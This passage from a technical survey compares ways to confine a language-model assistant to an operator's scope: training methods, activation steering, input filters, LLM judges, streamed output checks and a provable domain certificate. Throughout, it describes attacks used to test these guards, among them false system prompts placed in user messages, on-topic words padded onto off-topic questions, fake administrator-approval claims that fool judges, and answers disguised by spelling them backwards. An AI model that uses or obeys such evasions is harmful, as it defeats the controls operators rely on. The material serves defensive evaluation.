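With every method except prompting, the model refused at least 95 per cent of new requests from the kinds of task it was trained to reject. With prompting alone, it refused 70 per cent in the first setting and 33 per cent in the second. An operator that tests a fine-tuned model only on such requests could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem is solved. In the first setting, the same fine-tuned model refused 28 per cent of requests from unseen kinds of task, fewer than with prompting alone.

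These averages are rough because the two groups cover eight of the ten kinds of task in the study, leaving only question answering and the general requests as unseen kinds. The spread is also wide, at 23 percentage points either side of the 79 per cent average for Circuit Breakers.

Circuit Breakers refused exactly as many in-scope prompts as the system prompt did, because K preserves the original model's behaviour on accepted requests, including any mistaken refusals that the prompt causes. Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated these refusals. Its answers also scored higher than those from the prompt alone, at 0.46 versus 0.25 in the first setting and 0.26 versus 0.15 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format that the datasets expect, since most tasks are scored by overlap with a reference answer.

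### Variety in the rejected examples

Yunis and colleagues studied variety separately from quantity by keeping the number of rejected prompts fixed and spreading them over more kinds of task. Circuit Breakers refused unseen tasks better than supervised fine-tuning did when there were few kinds, but fine-tuning improved greatly with more kinds and became the better choice.

One likely reason is that a narrow set of examples doesn't show where the boundary lies. If every rejected example is a maths problem, "refuse maths" fits the training data as well as "refuse everything except banking", so fine-tuning may not teach the model the second rule. If the examples also include poems, recipes and legal questions, the main thing they have in common is that they are not about banking.

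Circuit Breakers responds differently because it trains the model's activations rather than a particular refusal sentence. Yunis and colleagues compared activations before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed only those near the end of the request, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout. On kinds of task not seen in training, Circuit Breakers changed the activations less, but still more than the other two methods did. More varied training data makes Circuit Breakers harder to train, probably because the same small set of added weights has to turn many different activation patterns away from their original directions.

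The exception was a model that the team scoped to a single summarisation task. When the only rejected examples were other summarisation tasks, Circuit Breakers refused few unseen kinds of task, while DPO did well. An operator with a narrow scope, such as a bank that wants questions about cards but not about loans, would be safest including closely related out-of-scope requests among the rejected examples. All the trained methods handled such requests well when the team included them in training.

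Applying supervised fine-tuning first and then Circuit Breakers is meant to combine the better answers of the first method with the wider refusals of the second. This largely worked in the first setting, where answer quality stayed at 0.46 and refusals of unseen kinds of task rose from 28 to 54 per cent. In the second setting, the layered model refused 26 per cent of in-scope prompts, more than with either method alone. Circuit Breakers alone refused more unseen tasks than the layered model in both settings. Layering is therefore mainly worthwhile when answer quality matters and the operator can check for over-refusal.

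### Attempts to get around the training

Zou and colleagues reported that the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent for Llama 3 8B, averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks. They argue in part that developers need only cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, however many ways users can ask for them. This advantage doesn't apply to scope, because developers would have to prevent every output outside one subject.

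The gains were smaller when Yunis and colleagues attacked scoped versions of Mistral 7B. One attack put a false system prompt into the user's message, naming a rejected task as the new scope. Others began with an accepted task before making the off-topic request, or used a second model to search for wordings that worked. Supervised fine-tuning and the prompt alone did poorly. Circuit Breakers, the layered version and the probe performed best, although the probe also refused many accepted requests. The team judged none of the methods close to perfect. The automated search covered only ten prompts per dataset, so its results are especially uncertain. None of the fixed attacks used the disguises that Lei and colleagues tested on system prompts.

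### Staying on topic through a conversation

Most of these tests use single requests, but customers often drift off topic halfway through a conversation. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, built a training set for this problem at the chip company NVIDIA. They had a language model invent 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, including health, insurance and banking. For each scenario, it wrote a detailed system prompt and two on-topic conversations, for a total of 1,080 conversations. For each conversation, it then wrote five distractors, which are user messages that try to pull the assistant off topic, and chose where to insert them. After a flight booking, for example, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The correct reply is a fixed sentence saying the assistant can only answer questions related to the scenario.

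The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and NVIDIA's own 43-billion-weight model. They left banking conversations out of the training data and used them for the test. Two experts also wrote 100 harder distractors for 20 of the banking conversations. The table shows percentages. The trained versions differ in whether GPT-4 Turbo or Mixtral generated the training conversations.

| Model | Generated distractors refused | Human-written distractors refused | On-topic turns answered, human-written test |
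|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 74.0 | 52.5 | 99.7 |
| **NVIDIA 43B, before** | 22.9 | 10.1 | 99.1 |
| **NVIDIA 43B, GPT-4 data** | 99.2 | 74.7 | 99.5 |
| **NVIDIA 43B, Mixtral data** | 99.8 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| **Llama 3 8B, before** | not given | 16.1 | 100.0 |
| **Llama 3 8B, Mixtral data** | not given | 81.0 | 99.5 |

The training clearly carried over to a new field, but less well than the near-perfect scores on generated distractors suggest. Distractors written by people stayed closer to the conversation, which made them harder to recognise as off topic. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, for example, a question about the best beaches nearby sounds like a more natural next step than a request for a good novel. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

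The scoring may favour the trained models a little. Sreedhar and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases from the fixed reply and similar wording, so an assistant that steered the customer back in its own words could count as a failure. All the models had the fixed reply in their instructions, but only these models had also been trained to use it.

These models are trained to keep to whatever scope the system prompt describes, whereas the models that Yunis and colleagues trained have one particular scope in their weights. The prompt is still a soft instruction that the operator can edit, but the training makes it stronger.

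### Steering refusals at run time

Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations while the model is processing a request. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a refusal vector to the activations, but only when a condition holds:

h′ = h + f · α · v

Here h is the activation at a layer, v is the refusal vector and α sets the strength of v. The refusal vector comes from comparing activations on examples that begin with a refusal and examples that begin by complying. The switch f is 1 if h is similar enough to a second vector that represents a topic, and 0 otherwise. Reversing this condition gives a rule such as "if the request is not about legal advice, refuse".

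The method was first used to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One model, Hermes 2 Pro, went from refusing 19.3 per cent of harmful requests to refusing 83.3 per cent, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to one topic, the models also refused questions from categories absent from the setup, including gambling and financial advice. The restriction worked less well when the permitted topic resembled the others. Confining a model to legal opinions was harder than confining it to hate speech, which is unlike most other text. A bank would probably also find its assistant harder to confine, because questions about tax or insurance use much of the same language as questions about banking.

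In *Steering to Say No* (February 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues extended the idea to models that take images as well as text. They found that a written rule often failed to make these models refuse, which left nothing useful to compare. They therefore appended a refusal to each out-of-scope question, recorded the activations as the model processed it, and subtracted the activations for the question alone. They then trained a small added network to shift the activations of out-of-scope questions in the direction of the difference and leave those of in-scope questions unchanged.

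The team trained on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions and tested four models on six subjects. By human judgement, models with steering refused between 79.5 and 99.5 per cent of out-of-scope questions and between 0 and 10.5 per cent of in-scope ones. After supervised fine-tuning on the same small set, refusals of out-of-scope questions varied from 7.5 to 100 per cent. With the system prompt, they never exceeded 28.5 per cent. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so these results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request than the tests by Yunis and colleagues.

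One part of the loss keeps the average shift for in-scope questions at right angles to the average shift for out-of-scope questions. When Yang and colleagues removed this part from one model, the model refused between 80.5 and 100 per cent of in-scope questions, but it refused out-of-scope questions about as often as before.

### Old models and later evidence

All these scope experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, most with 13 billion weights or fewer. Even the 2026 steering study tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Idefics3. The prompting results are probably the most outdated. Models followed topic rules far better in the 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, so the 42 and 28 per cent for Mistral 7B are a poor guide to how well prompting works now. Training probably has a smaller advantage over prompting on current models, at least for plain off-topic requests.

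Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the whole comparison on newer models, but some later work addresses parts of it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a method related to the probe that doesn't require collecting varied examples of requests to reject. It learns how activation patterns usually change from layer to layer on in-scope text, then flags requests whose patterns change differently. Out-of-scope requests close to the scope were much harder to detect than distant ones. On a dataset that divides customer requests into 150 narrow purposes, results for the smaller of the two models tested fell sharply. Both models are versions of Google's Gemma 2, which also dates from 2024.

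The closest newer evidence on preference training concerns harmful requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports applying DPO to several models after supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen 7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18.6 to 13.7 per cent and refusals of harmful ones from 92.4 to 89.5 per cent. In Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.0 to 31.3 per cent and refusals of harmful ones from 92.8 to 96.2 per cent. The low over-refusal that Yunis and colleagues found with DPO on Mistral may therefore not carry over to other models.

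### When the operator changes the scope

Suppose the bank starts offering mortgages, but mortgage questions were among the rejected examples in its training data. Adding mortgages to the system prompt may not be enough, because training that withstands a false system prompt from a user may also withstand a genuine change from the operator. The bank would then have to move those examples to the accepted set and train the model again.

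Training takes fairly little compute and data. Yunis and colleagues used 128 to 512 training steps, depending on the method, and found that most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Because LoRA keeps the added weights separate, the bank can return to the earlier version if the new one fails. Testing is likely to take longer, especially for Circuit Breakers, whose results varied widely with small changes in the number of steps and whose best layers differed between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless varied rejected examples are hard to get.

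Other methods make it easier to change the scope. A probe needs retraining, but the main model doesn't. With conditional steering, the operator computes a new topic vector and searches for the best layer and threshold. Lee and colleagues could repeat most of their experiments within an hour. With a model trained on the NVIDIA conversations, the operator only needs to edit the system prompt and rerun its tests.

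Changing the model is more disruptive than changing the scope. The example requests remain useful, but added weights, probes and steering vectors work only with the model they were made for. An operator that rents a closed model usually cannot read or alter its activations, and can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service. A separately trained topic classifier doesn't need this access, because it uses only the text of the question.

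## Filters that check the question before the model sees it

Input filters range from simple word lists to language models that judge each question. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Can you write a Python script that sorts my card payments by date?" The question is out of scope, although it mentions card payments. Whether it reaches the model depends on the kind of filter.

### Words and intents

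A word list checks only whether a question contains a banned word, so it has no score or threshold, and the check takes almost no time. A list that bans "Python" would block a request for "some Python code" but not the same request for "some code".

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) built filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They say word lists cause few false blocks but miss many questions they should block, because synonyms and variant spellings get past them. Blocking the customer disputing a payment to Python Pets would be one of the false blocks.

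Chatbots that predate large language models often relied on intent classifiers. An intent is a purpose, such as reporting a lost card. The classifier gives each intent a probability based on the question, and the chatbot acts on the most probable one. To reject questions that fit no intent, developers can train an extra out-of-scope class on examples of such questions, or reject any question whose highest probability is below a threshold. A standard test for this is CLINC150, a dataset from 2019 with 150 intents in ten fields, including banking, and a separate set of out-of-scope questions. The classifiers in the original study were good at telling the intents apart but often failed to recognise the out-of-scope questions.

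An intent classifier could easily mistake the script request for a request to see recent transactions. In an old chatbot, this mistake did little harm because the customer only received a list of payments. If a language model is behind the filter, the same mistake lets the model write the script. These classifiers are still attractive because they are inexpensive. According to Rzepka and colleagues, simple ones need only a few thousand examples and run quickly on an ordinary processor.

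### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A model computes it, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The operator collects n questions that the assistant should answer, computes their embeddings e₁ to eₙ, and averages them:

C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

This average is called the centroid. When a new question arrives with embedding q, the filter computes the cosine of the angle between q and C, which is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. It blocks the question if

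cos(q, C) < T

where T is the threshold. The script request is partly about payments and partly about programming, so its similarity to the centroid would probably be middling and the result would depend on T. If T is too high the filter blocks legitimate questions, and if it is too low irrelevant ones get through. Rzepka and colleagues chose the T that sorted the most training questions correctly. They had 86 questions about export controls, written by an expert, and 86 off-topic ones.

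They then imitated users who add on-topic vocabulary to an off-topic question. They took 6,582 terms from a booklet on export controls and put one to five of them at random in front of each off-topic question. They also tested a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between the embeddings of the two groups. The table shows the percentage of 336 off-topic questions that each filter refused.

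| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term added | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term added | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BGE Gemma 2** | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 51.5 |
| **BGE-M3** | 71.4 | 28.6 | 97.0 | 70.2 |
| **Multilingual E5** | 55.1 | 8.9 | 98.2 | 68.5 |
| **Japanese BERT** | 71.4 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 64.3 |
| **Sentence-BERT** | 78.0 | 19.6 | 89.3 | 56.5 |

In Rzepka and colleagues' figures, the SVM refused more of these questions than the centroid at both levels with four of the five embedding models. The centroid resisted this attack better only with the Gemma 2 embeddings, although they conclude that it is the more resistant of the two.

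The perfect score also calls for caution because the tests contained only off-topic questions. Training used all 86 export control questions, so the study doesn't show how many new legitimate questions the filter would block. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that any added text, even relevant terms, moves a question away from the centre of the topic. If they are right, a customer's long explanation of a genuine problem might do the same.

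Most of the delay comes from computing the embedding, since comparing it with thousands of stored ones can take less than a millisecond. On the researchers' laptop, the Gemma 2 model usually took about ten times as long as Sentence-BERT.

### Reading the scope and the question together

An embedding filter needs a new set of example questions for every assistant. A classifier can avoid this by reading the system prompt as well as the question and estimating whether the question is relevant to the prompt. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, developed two such classifiers for Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). They wanted a filter to be ready before an assistant launched, when there were no questions from real users yet.

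The researchers first defined what counts as off topic, including awkward cases such as very short questions and questions in several languages. They then had GPT-4o write system prompts and, for each one, on-topic and off-topic questions. To vary the results, they changed the subject, the question length and the randomness of the model's output, and inserted random words into the instructions. This produced more than two million prompt-question pairs, split evenly between on-topic and off-topic.

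The first classifier, a cross-encoder, joins the system prompt and the question into one text and processes them together. The second, a bi-encoder, computes a separate embedding for each and passes both embeddings through further trained layers. Both classifiers output the probability that the question is off topic, and the filter blocks the question if that probability reaches the threshold. For the script request, the classifier has to recognise that the task is programming even though the data comes from a bank account.

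Chua and colleagues tested the classifiers on 17,201 generated pairs they had held back. Precision is the share of blocked questions that were off topic, and recall is the share of off-topic questions the filter blocked.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-encoder, trained on the generated pairs** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Bi-encoder, trained on the generated pairs** | 0.99 | 0.95 |
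| **Cross-encoder without this training** | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| **Embedding similarity with a threshold** | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| **Comparison with six labelled examples** | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| **GPT-4o mini as a separate judge** | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| **GPT-4o instructed to refuse, no filter** | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The cross-encoder was nearly useless before training. Half the questions were off topic, so blocking every question would have given a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1. Precision would be lower for an assistant that receives a smaller share of off-topic questions. Embedding similarity also did poorly, missing more than half of the off-topic questions.

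The two language models came close to the trained classifiers. With an even split between on-topic and off-topic questions, GPT-4o mini would have blocked about 5 per cent of on-topic questions and the cross-encoder about 1 per cent. GPT-4o did well with only an instruction, so the main reasons to use a trained filter are its lower cost and its independence from the answering model. On a Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, the bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per question and the cross-encoder 0.031.

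These results are probably better than the filter would achieve with real users, because a language model wrote both the training and test questions. The classifiers also had recall of at least 0.90 on questions that Gemini, Claude and Llama models generated, but real users may write quite differently. GovTech has used the filter internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues give no error rates from that use, and they recommend retraining on real questions once these are available.

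### A second language model as judge

Operators can also have a second language model judge each question against a description of the scope. In an example from OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a prompt tells GPT-4o mini that the allowed topics are cats and dogs and asks it to reply "allowed" or "not_allowed". When a user wants to talk about horses, the judge replies "not_allowed" and the software sends a fixed message. The sample code blocks the answer only when the judge's reply is exactly "not_allowed", so an answer would get through if the judge wrote "Not allowed." An operator adapting the code should instead send the answer only when the reply is exactly "allowed".

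OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made check that returns a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The operator chooses the judge model, describes the business and sets the lowest confidence at which the check acts, which is 0.7 in the example. If the judge flagged the script request with a confidence of 0.6, the request would pass. The documentation's sample result has a confidence of 0.85 but is not flagged, so the score seems to be the judge's confidence in whichever verdict it gave. If so, it differs from the output of GovTech's classifiers, which is the probability that the question is off topic.

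NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding filters and other checks to an assistant, has a judge that gives a label without a score. NVIDIA's *Topic Control* explains that the operator writes the scope as a list of rules, and the toolkit adds an instruction to reply only "on-topic" or "off-topic". The judge is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on the training conversations by Sreedhar and colleagues. If the judge mislabeled the script request, the operator would have no threshold to adjust and could only reword the rules or retrain the judge.

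The wording of a judge's instructions can make it stricter or more lenient. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) gives GPT-4o one set of valid example questions and one set of adversarial ones, and tells it to reject any question that does not clearly match the valid set. The instructions also have to cover messages that have no topic. The help desk of the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, has a judge screen messages before it searches its documents. According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), the judge's instructions permit greetings and questions about depositing structures, and exclude sales pitches and job applications.

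A judge is usually the slowest kind of filter, since it requires another call to a language model. OpenAI suggests starting the judge and the answering model at the same time and discarding the answer if the judge rejects the question. The customer then waits only for the slower of the two. However, the answering model still receives rejected questions, so the operator may pay for part of an answer that nobody sees. Running both at once would also be unsafe for an assistant that can make payments, because the model might make one before the judge has finished.

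Running several filters at once can cause errors. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that if one filter alters the question, for example to remove personal data, the results may depend on which filter finishes first. NVIDIA recommends running such filters one after another.

Operators can reduce the average delay with a cascade, in which a fast filter handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a slower filter. The bank might accept questions with an off-topic probability below 0.2, block those above 0.8 and send the rest, probably including the script request, to a judge.

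### Choosing the threshold

Adjusting the threshold of any filter that gives a score can reduce misses but increase false blocks, or the reverse. Suppose the cross-encoder gives the script request a probability of 0.55. A threshold of 0.4 would block it, and a threshold of 0.6 would let it through. Chua and colleagues report that thresholds at GovTech are typically between 0.4 and 0.6. OpenAI's guide recommends choosing the threshold by testing on labelled examples and weighing the harm from each kind of error, since false blocks annoy customers and misses can do lasting harm to the business.

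Moving the threshold doesn't make the filter better at telling the two kinds of question apart. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies filters on agents' actions and proves that there is a limit to how far any rule using the same information can reduce false blocks at a given miss rate. If a filter is already at that limit, the operator can improve it only by giving it more information, such as the earlier messages in the conversation. Most filters are not at the limit, so a better classifier can also help.

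A filter that misses few attacks can block many legitimate instructions. Ray used 23 models as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a security test for agents. Of these, 97 were legitimate and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. With a threshold intended to keep misses to 10 per cent, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate instructions. This was partly because few attacks were available for setting the threshold, so it had to be cautious.

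### Why accuracy misleads

The best test on real off-topic questions comes from the bank JPMorgan Chase. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to filter questions sent to a cash-management chatbot. They started with 250 harmless questions from real users. One language model invented off-topic questions, and another tried to tell them from the real ones and explained its reasoning. A further step used the explanations to rewrite the first model's instructions so that the next batch would look more realistic. The team then trained Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the 250 real questions and 250 invented ones.

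The test set contained only real questions, which people had labelled as on topic (154) or off topic (46). Lakara and colleagues report accuracy, the share of questions that the filter classified correctly, and macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 averages the F1 for on-topic questions and the F1 for off-topic ones, so the two groups count equally even though there are far fewer off-topic questions.

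A filter that never blocks anything is right about all 154 on-topic questions and wrong about all 46 off-topic questions, so its accuracy is 154 ÷ 200, or 77 per cent. For on-topic questions, its precision is 0.77 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.77 ÷ 1.77 = 0.87. For off-topic questions, its F1 is 0. The macro F1 is the average of the two, or about 0.44.

The table compares this imaginary filter with the real ones. Lakara and colleagues do not report the first row or the two columns of counts, which are calculated from the published scores. The counts are approximate because the scores are rounded.

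| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Off-topic blocked, of 46 | On-topic blocked, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never blocks** | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemma 3 1B, untrained** | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.2 as judge** | 0.72 | 0.45 | 2 | 12 |
| **Nomic embedding classifier** | 0.73 | 0.54 | 9 | 17 |
| **Gemma 3 1B, Fence training** | 0.76 | 0.66 | 22 | 24 |

An operator choosing by accuracy would pick the untrained Gemma, which scored highest of the four real filters, apparently because it blocked nothing. Training lowered its accuracy slightly, but the trained version was the only filter that caught a substantial share of the off-topic questions.

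Macro F1 ranks the filters more sensibly, but it doesn't show the two error rates, which a bank most needs to know. The trained Gemma, which scored 0.66, missed about half of the off-topic questions and turned away roughly one in six legitimate ones. Many operators would find that unacceptable, and reporting the two rates separately would have made the problem obvious.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.2, a version from December 2025, caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic questions, but GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, had caught 99 per cent in GovTech's test. The questions probably explain the difference. GPT-4o invented GovTech's off-topic questions, such as requests for a Python program, whereas users of a cash management chatbot may mostly stray into neighbouring subjects. The prompt may also have contributed. Lakara and colleagues had another language model write it to avoid favouring either side,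 and a careful description of the scope might have worked better. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 46 off-topic questions, all from one chatbot.

How the training questions were made mattered a great deal. The same Gemma model reached a macro F1 of only 0.45 when trained on questions written in a single pass, without the rounds of criticism and rewriting.

### Questions that filters get wrong

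Some questions make sense only in context. A customer who has just asked about wire fees might type "And for students?", which doesn't mention banking. A filter that checks only the latest message may well block it. Chua and colleagues tested single questions and left conversations to future work. NVIDIA's judge processes the whole conversation, which should help with follow-ups. But long conversations can make a judge less reliable, and OpenAI's guide mentions customers who limit their filters to the latest message for that reason. The software could instead have a model rewrite each follow-up as a complete question before the filter checks it, but this adds another delay.

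Mixed questions are hard to filter because a single verdict has to cover the whole message. Suppose the customer asks, "What is my card limit, and can you write a script that sorts my payments?" Blocking the message refuses a legitimate question, and accepting it lets the coding request through. *Restrict to Topic Guardrail*, a filter for sites built with the Drupal web software, has a judge name the topics in a message. The message passes if at least one topic is on the operator's allowed list and none is on the barred list. The customer's message would therefore pass unless the bank had barred programming. Splitting the message and checking each part might help, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how filters handle mixed questions.

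(Drupal's filter can also fail at the matching stage. Its "semantic" mode compares the spelling of the judge's topics with the operator's list, and the default threshold is 0.75. The documentation gives the example of a judge that returns "banana fruit" for "banana". By the usual formula for the function it uses, that pair scores 2 × 6 ÷ 18, or 0.67, and would not match.)

People also find topics near the border hard to classify. A bank may not have decided whether its assistant should explain how tax applies to savings interest. Rules that look clear can also exclude more than the operator intended. One of NVIDIA's example rules forbids information about other companies' products, which would stop a bank's assistant from helping a customer compare its credit card with a rival's before applying. To select exam questions for their test, Lei and colleagues used a judge prompt with three labels: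 in the domain, related but outside it, and unrelated. An operator could use similar labels and direct customers with related questions to the right department.

New wording is hardest to test for, because the operator has to guess what users will write. Chua and colleagues tested their classifiers on three collections of harmful requests, pairing each request with a random system prompt from their own data. The cross-encoder had been slightly better on generated questions, but it caught 83 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, while the bi-encoder caught 99 per cent. The bi-encoder also did better on the other two collections. So a small lead on generated questions is a poor reason to choose one classifier over another.

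Users can also write text aimed at the judge. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the attacks from AgentDojo and gave them to 11 models acting as judges. For eight of them, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 22.9 to 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such increase. These judges were looking for unsafe instructions, so the numbers do not carry over to judges that check topics, but a bank's judge also has to read whatever the customer writes.

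### Using a filter built for something else

Ray's results suggest that an operator can't rely on a filter for harmful content to enforce scope as well. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, flagged 85 per cent of the violations in a set of 60 agent actions and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of the legitimate ones. On the AgentDojo instructions, it flagged only 54 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of the rest. Ray attributes the drop to a mismatch between the harms Llama Guard was built to recognise and the rules the attacks would break.

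Both sets are small, and neither tests filtering by topic. But a filter for harmful content is not designed to block a request for a Python script, because the request contains nothing harmful.

A topic filter may catch harmful requests better than a harm filter catches off-topic ones, because most harmful requests have nothing to do with a narrow assistant's job. That is why the GovTech classifiers caught so many harmful requests without any training on harm. The random pairing of requests with system prompts made this easier, though, since few of the requests would have matched the prompt. If a customer asks a bank's assistant how to split cash deposits so that nobody reports them, a topic filter may well accept the question because it is about accounts, and the bank would need a separate filter to catch it.

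## Checks on the answer, and a limit that can be proved

An output check can use the same methods as an input filter, from word lists to a second language model, but it has more information because it examines the answer. If a disguised request for Python code gets past an input filter, a useful answer will still contain code, which is easy to detect.

Checking the answer also helps with other questions that input filters get wrong. A filter may block the follow-up "And for students?", but an answer that gives the student fee for a wire transfer is clearly about banking. If a customer asks for their card limit and a script in one message, software can deliver the limit and remove the script. A check with access to the bank's price list can also compare the fee in the answer with the real one, which an input filter can't do because it runs before the model has stated any fee.

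Output checks also have gaps. A user can ask the model to disguise the answer as well, for example by spelling it backwards. By the time a check blocks an answer, the operator has already paid for it. If the assistant can make payments, a check on its final message comes too late to stop them.

### Delay and streamed text

Assistants normally stream their answers, displaying each word as the model writes it. A check that needs the whole answer prevents this. If the model takes ten seconds to write an answer, the customer sees nothing for ten seconds plus the time the check takes. If the software streams the text anyway and checks it at the end, the customer may already have read an off-topic answer.

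A check can also run while the answer is being written. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the text after every new token. A few words often don't show where an answer is going, so *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks once per sentence. It holds each sentence in a buffer while a small guard model checks everything written so far and the main model writes the next sentence. The customer waits for the first sentence and then receives the rest at close to normal speed.

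Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5 per cent of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. It wrongly flagged an average of 7.41 per cent of safe answers at some point, with rates as high as 15.2 per cent on individual test sets. Repeated checking gives every safe answer several chances to be wrongly stopped, and guard models designed for complete answers can do such checking very badly. On the test set that Yu and colleagues built, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59.41 per cent of safe answers. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 7.35 per cent, but it caught only 31.12 per cent of the unsafe ones within two sentences.

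*Predict, Don't React* (2026) goes further and trains a guard to predict whether the rest of an answer is likely to be harmful, so it can stop the answer before any harm appears. All three systems look for harm, and their error rates may not hold for topic checks. An answer that begins "You can sort your payments by date" might continue with instructions for the bank's app or with a script, so a topic check would probably have to wait longer than a harm check before it could decide.

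### Certificates for answers

Every check and filter so far has a measured error rate, which may rise when users try something new. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an output check with a proven bound that holds however the user words the question.

Let x be the text that the model receives and y a complete answer. L(y|x) is the probability that the main model L writes exactly y when it receives x, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token of y. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

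L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every possible x

"Every possible x" includes meaningless strings and attacks nobody has discovered yet. An ordinary model has no useful certificate of this kind, because a user can ask it to repeat a given text, and the probability that it outputs that text may then be close to 1.

A domain certificate extends this to a set F of forbidden answers. It is a single number ε such that

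L(y|x) ≤ ε for every possible x and every y in F

The operator decides what goes into F, which need not contain everything off topic. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would want to extract an answer and whether it could do harm. By that standard, a medical assistant's F should include a guide to tax fraud but can leave out endless repetitions of "The sky is blue". A love poem is harmless, but an operator might still include poems because generating them uses computing power.

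Nobody can write out all of F, so Emde and colleagues use a finite list of off-topic answers in its place. They prove the domain certificate only for the answers on that list.

### How VALID works

The VALID algorithm adds a second, small language model called the guide, which learns only from text within the scope. For a bank, that text would be answers about accounts, cards and loans. G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to the answer y without ever receiving the customer's question.

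The main model first proposes an answer y of N tokens. The software computes L(y|x) and G(y) and accepts the answer if

log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

where k is a limit that the operator chooses. The ratio is high when the main model finds an answer much more likely than the guide does, which suggests that the answer is off topic. If the check rejects the answer, the main model proposes another, up to T times. If all T fail, the assistant declines.

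Let M(y|x) be the probability that this whole system returns y. It can do so only if, on some attempt, the main model proposes y and the check accepts it. If the log ratio for y is above kN, the check rejects y every time, so M(y|x) is 0. Otherwise, rearranging the acceptance rule gives

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

The main model proposes y with probability L(y|x) on each attempt, so no single attempt can return y with a probability above the right-hand side. There are at most T attempts, and adding them up gives

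M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The question x does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of the question can raise the bound. Wording that makes the main model more likely to write a forbidden answer also raises the ratio, and the check rejects the answer if the ratio is above the limit. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". Telling the model to repeat the sentence makes it very likely, so the check may reject it. Asking which animal drinks milk makes the same sentence less likely, so the check may accept it, but the model will seldom write it. An attacker's best question makes the forbidden answer just unlikely enough to pass, and the bound still limits the chance that the system returns it.

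### A worked example

Suppose k = 2, T = 1 and the main model proposes a 20-token answer, giving each token a probability of 0.1. The log ratio may then be at most 2 × 20 = 40. The table compares an answer about cards with one containing Python code, using per-token probabilities from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

| | Answer about cards | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| **Main model's probability per token** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
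| **Guide's probability per token** | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Log ratio per token** | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 10 = 3.32 |
| **Log ratio for 20 tokens** | 20 | 66.4 |
| **Result** | Accepted | Rejected |
| **Bound for any question** | 2⁴⁰ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ | 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸ |

For this question, the system never returns the Python answer. The bound of 10⁻²⁸ covers all the other questions a user might ask to get the same 20 tokens.

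The limit has to grow with the length of the answer because the log ratio does. With a fixed limit of 40, the check would reject a 50-token answer about cards, which has a log ratio of 50, but accept 10 tokens of Python, which have a ratio of 33.2.

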